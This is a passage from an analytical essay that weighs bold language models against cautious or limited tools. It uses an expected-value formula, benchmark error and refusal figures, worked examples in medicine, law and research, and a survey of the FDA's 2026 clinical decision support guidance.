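### Paying for checks

The alternative to a cautious tool is a bold one with somebody checking its answers. Suppose the check catches a share *s* of the errors and costs *k* points per answer, and that the user treats a caught error as a refusal worth 0. Then

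value = *c* − *L* × (1 − *s*) × *w* − *k* × (*c* + *w*)

Checking effectively reduces *L*. If a check catches 90% of errors, a user with an *L* of 10 can choose as if *L* were 1, apart from the effort of checking. With *L* = 10 and *k* = 0.1, the values per 100 questions are as follows.

| Share of errors caught | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | −153 | 10 | 26 |
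| 50% | −51 | 28 | 32 |
| 90% | 37 | 47 | 41 |
| 98% | 55 | 51 | 43 |

The powerful tool can be the better choice, but only if checks catch nearly all of its errors. Fable 5.1 outperforms Argon when checks catch about 92% of errors, and Carbon when they catch about 96%. Experts who judge answers by reading them catch far fewer, but looking up citations in a court database could reach that level for invented cases.

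The check must also be quick. At *k* = 0.25 and 98% of errors caught, Fable 5.1 and Carbon are about level, because Fable 5.1 gives more answers to check. If checking takes as long as finding the answer independently, there is little point in asking the model. The formula also assumes that the checker never rejects a right answer, so it overstates how well every tool in the table does, especially the one that answers most often.

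In AA-AnalystAgent, another Artificial Analysis test, an agent answers 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents five times each, and gets credit for a question only if all five answers are right. Artificial Analysis' reason is that such an agent is "only useful if its answers hold up without re-checking". An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt would score only about 59%. Requiring five right answers is sensible when a figure goes straight into a company's accounts, but too strict when an accountant will recalculate it anyway.

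### What the numbers leave out

The break-even point of 1 applies to AA-Omniscience, whose questions are deliberately hard. On an easier set, a bold tool might get 95 questions in 100 right and 4 wrong, and a cautious one 85 right and 0.5 wrong. They would break even at an *L* of about 2.9, and the bold tool would remain worth using until *L* reached about 24. The best model also depends on the subject. Models from three laboratories led the six fields in AA-Omniscience when it launched, so a law firm needs figures for law.

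The models might also have declined to answer more often if the test had stated the penalty for a wrong answer, as other models did in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. Fable 5.1 would therefore probably do better than −153 for a user who explained that a wrong answer was ten times as bad as a right answer was good.

A single value of *L* hides how much errors differ in harm. Suppose 99 wrong answers in 100 do 1 point of harm each and the last does 1,000. The average *L* is about 11, almost all of it from that last error. Someone who estimates *L* from a few dozen ordinary mistakes will very likely put it near 1 and choose the bold tool. It is safer to start with the worst plausible error and ask how often it might happen.

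Errors that many users share are even harder to weigh. Suppose 10,000 doctors each look up the dose of the same drug for one patient, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong. About 100 patients receive a wrong dose, and colleagues or pharmacists will notice some of these cases because other doctors prescribe a different dose. If all the doctors instead use one model that has a 1% chance of having learned the wrong dose, there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 patients receive it and a 99% chance that none do. The average number of wrong doses is the same, but the second situation is worse because a second opinion from the same model confirms the mistake, and a health system can cope with 100 poisonings more easily than with 10,000. Although the developer can correct a shared error for everyone at once, a hospital that chooses a tool for all its staff should still use a higher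 *L* than a single doctor would.

### A dose, a case search and an idea

A limited tool such as a formulary is clearly a better choice than a language model when a doctor needs the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. With *L* at 100, a tool's error rate among the answers it gives must be below 1%. Argon's rate on AA-Omniscience is over 4%. Models surely do better on common doses than on those questions, but a hospital would need evidence of that, and it would have to see about 300 test questions answered without an error to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. If a formulary covers 90% of the drugs doctors ask about, and doctors misread it once in a thousand questions, it is worth 90 − 100 × 0.1, or 80 points per 100 questions, and a pharmacist can answer the rest. A doctor could also ask a language model and check the dose in the formulary, but the formulary alone would have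 given the answer.

A lawyer starting a search for relevant cases has much less to lose. An irrelevant or nonexistent case wastes a few minutes, so *L* might be 0.2, while a refusal may leave a useful case undiscovered. Fable 5.1 is the best of the three models at that value of *L*. But *L* rises sharply when the lawyer copies a case from the search results into a court filing, even though the case and the model are the same. It makes sense to search with Fable 5.1 and then look up and read every case before citing it. A law firm that uses one tool and one checking rule for all legal research will probably get one of these stages wrong.

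A scientist who wants an idea for an experiment can tolerate an extremely unreliable tool. If one suggestion in twenty is good, the model is worth using as long as the good one is worth more than the time spent reading the nineteen bad ones. This is easily true if each suggestion takes five minutes to read and a good one leads to months of useful work. A tool that suggested only safe ideas would be nearly useless, because the scientist has probably thought of those already. Errors do more harm in the facts behind the idea, such as a claim that two chemicals are safe to mix, and the scientist should look those up as carefully as the doctor looks up the dose.

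### What regulators require

American regulators deal with the choice mainly by asking whether a professional can check the software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of the exclusion in January 2026, in the guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must meet four criteria, which law firms and the CITI Program, a provider of research training, have summarised:

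- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as those from a diagnostic device (Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026)).
- It works with medical information, which includes patient data and trusted clinical references.
- It supports the clinician's decision and does not drive it.
- It lets the clinician "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the clinician need not rely primarily on them (Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026)).

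None of the four criteria sets a maximum error rate. The law assumes that the share of errors caught, *s* in the formula, is high whenever a clinician can look at the reasons. The evidence on whether clinicians do look, and whether they then recognise a mistake, is discouraging. A language model that answers any medical question and links to its sources might plausibly meet the criteria even if nobody has measured its error rate.

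Treating patients fits the formula better. Software for patients and caregivers generally counts as a device, according to the CITI Program, and patients usually can't easily judge the basis for a recommendation. Urgency also matters, because a doctor with two minutes to act can't review much. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use and reliance on unvalidated data among the features that can bring software under FDA oversight.

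The 2026 revision moves towards lighter regulation. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician. Such advice is the hardest to check by comparison because it comes with no alternatives. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the guidance never specifically mentions AI. They also found it unusual for the FDA to make such substantial changes without seeking public comment. Guidance of this kind is not legally enforceable, but it describes how the agency currently interprets the law (Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*).

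These rules do little to steer hospitals towards limited tools. A simple dose calculator for patients may face device regulation that doesn't apply to a general-purpose model for doctors, even if the calculator is far more dependable. To help hospitals compare the tools, a regulator could require developers to test them on questions from their intended use and publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, with harmful errors counted separately. Hospitals could then make the comparison using their own value of *L*.

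Courts generally let lawyers choose their tools and punish false filings afterward, as in *Mata v. Avianca*. This gives lawyers a reason to raise their own *L*, but only for the kinds of error that a judge or an opponent is likely to notice.
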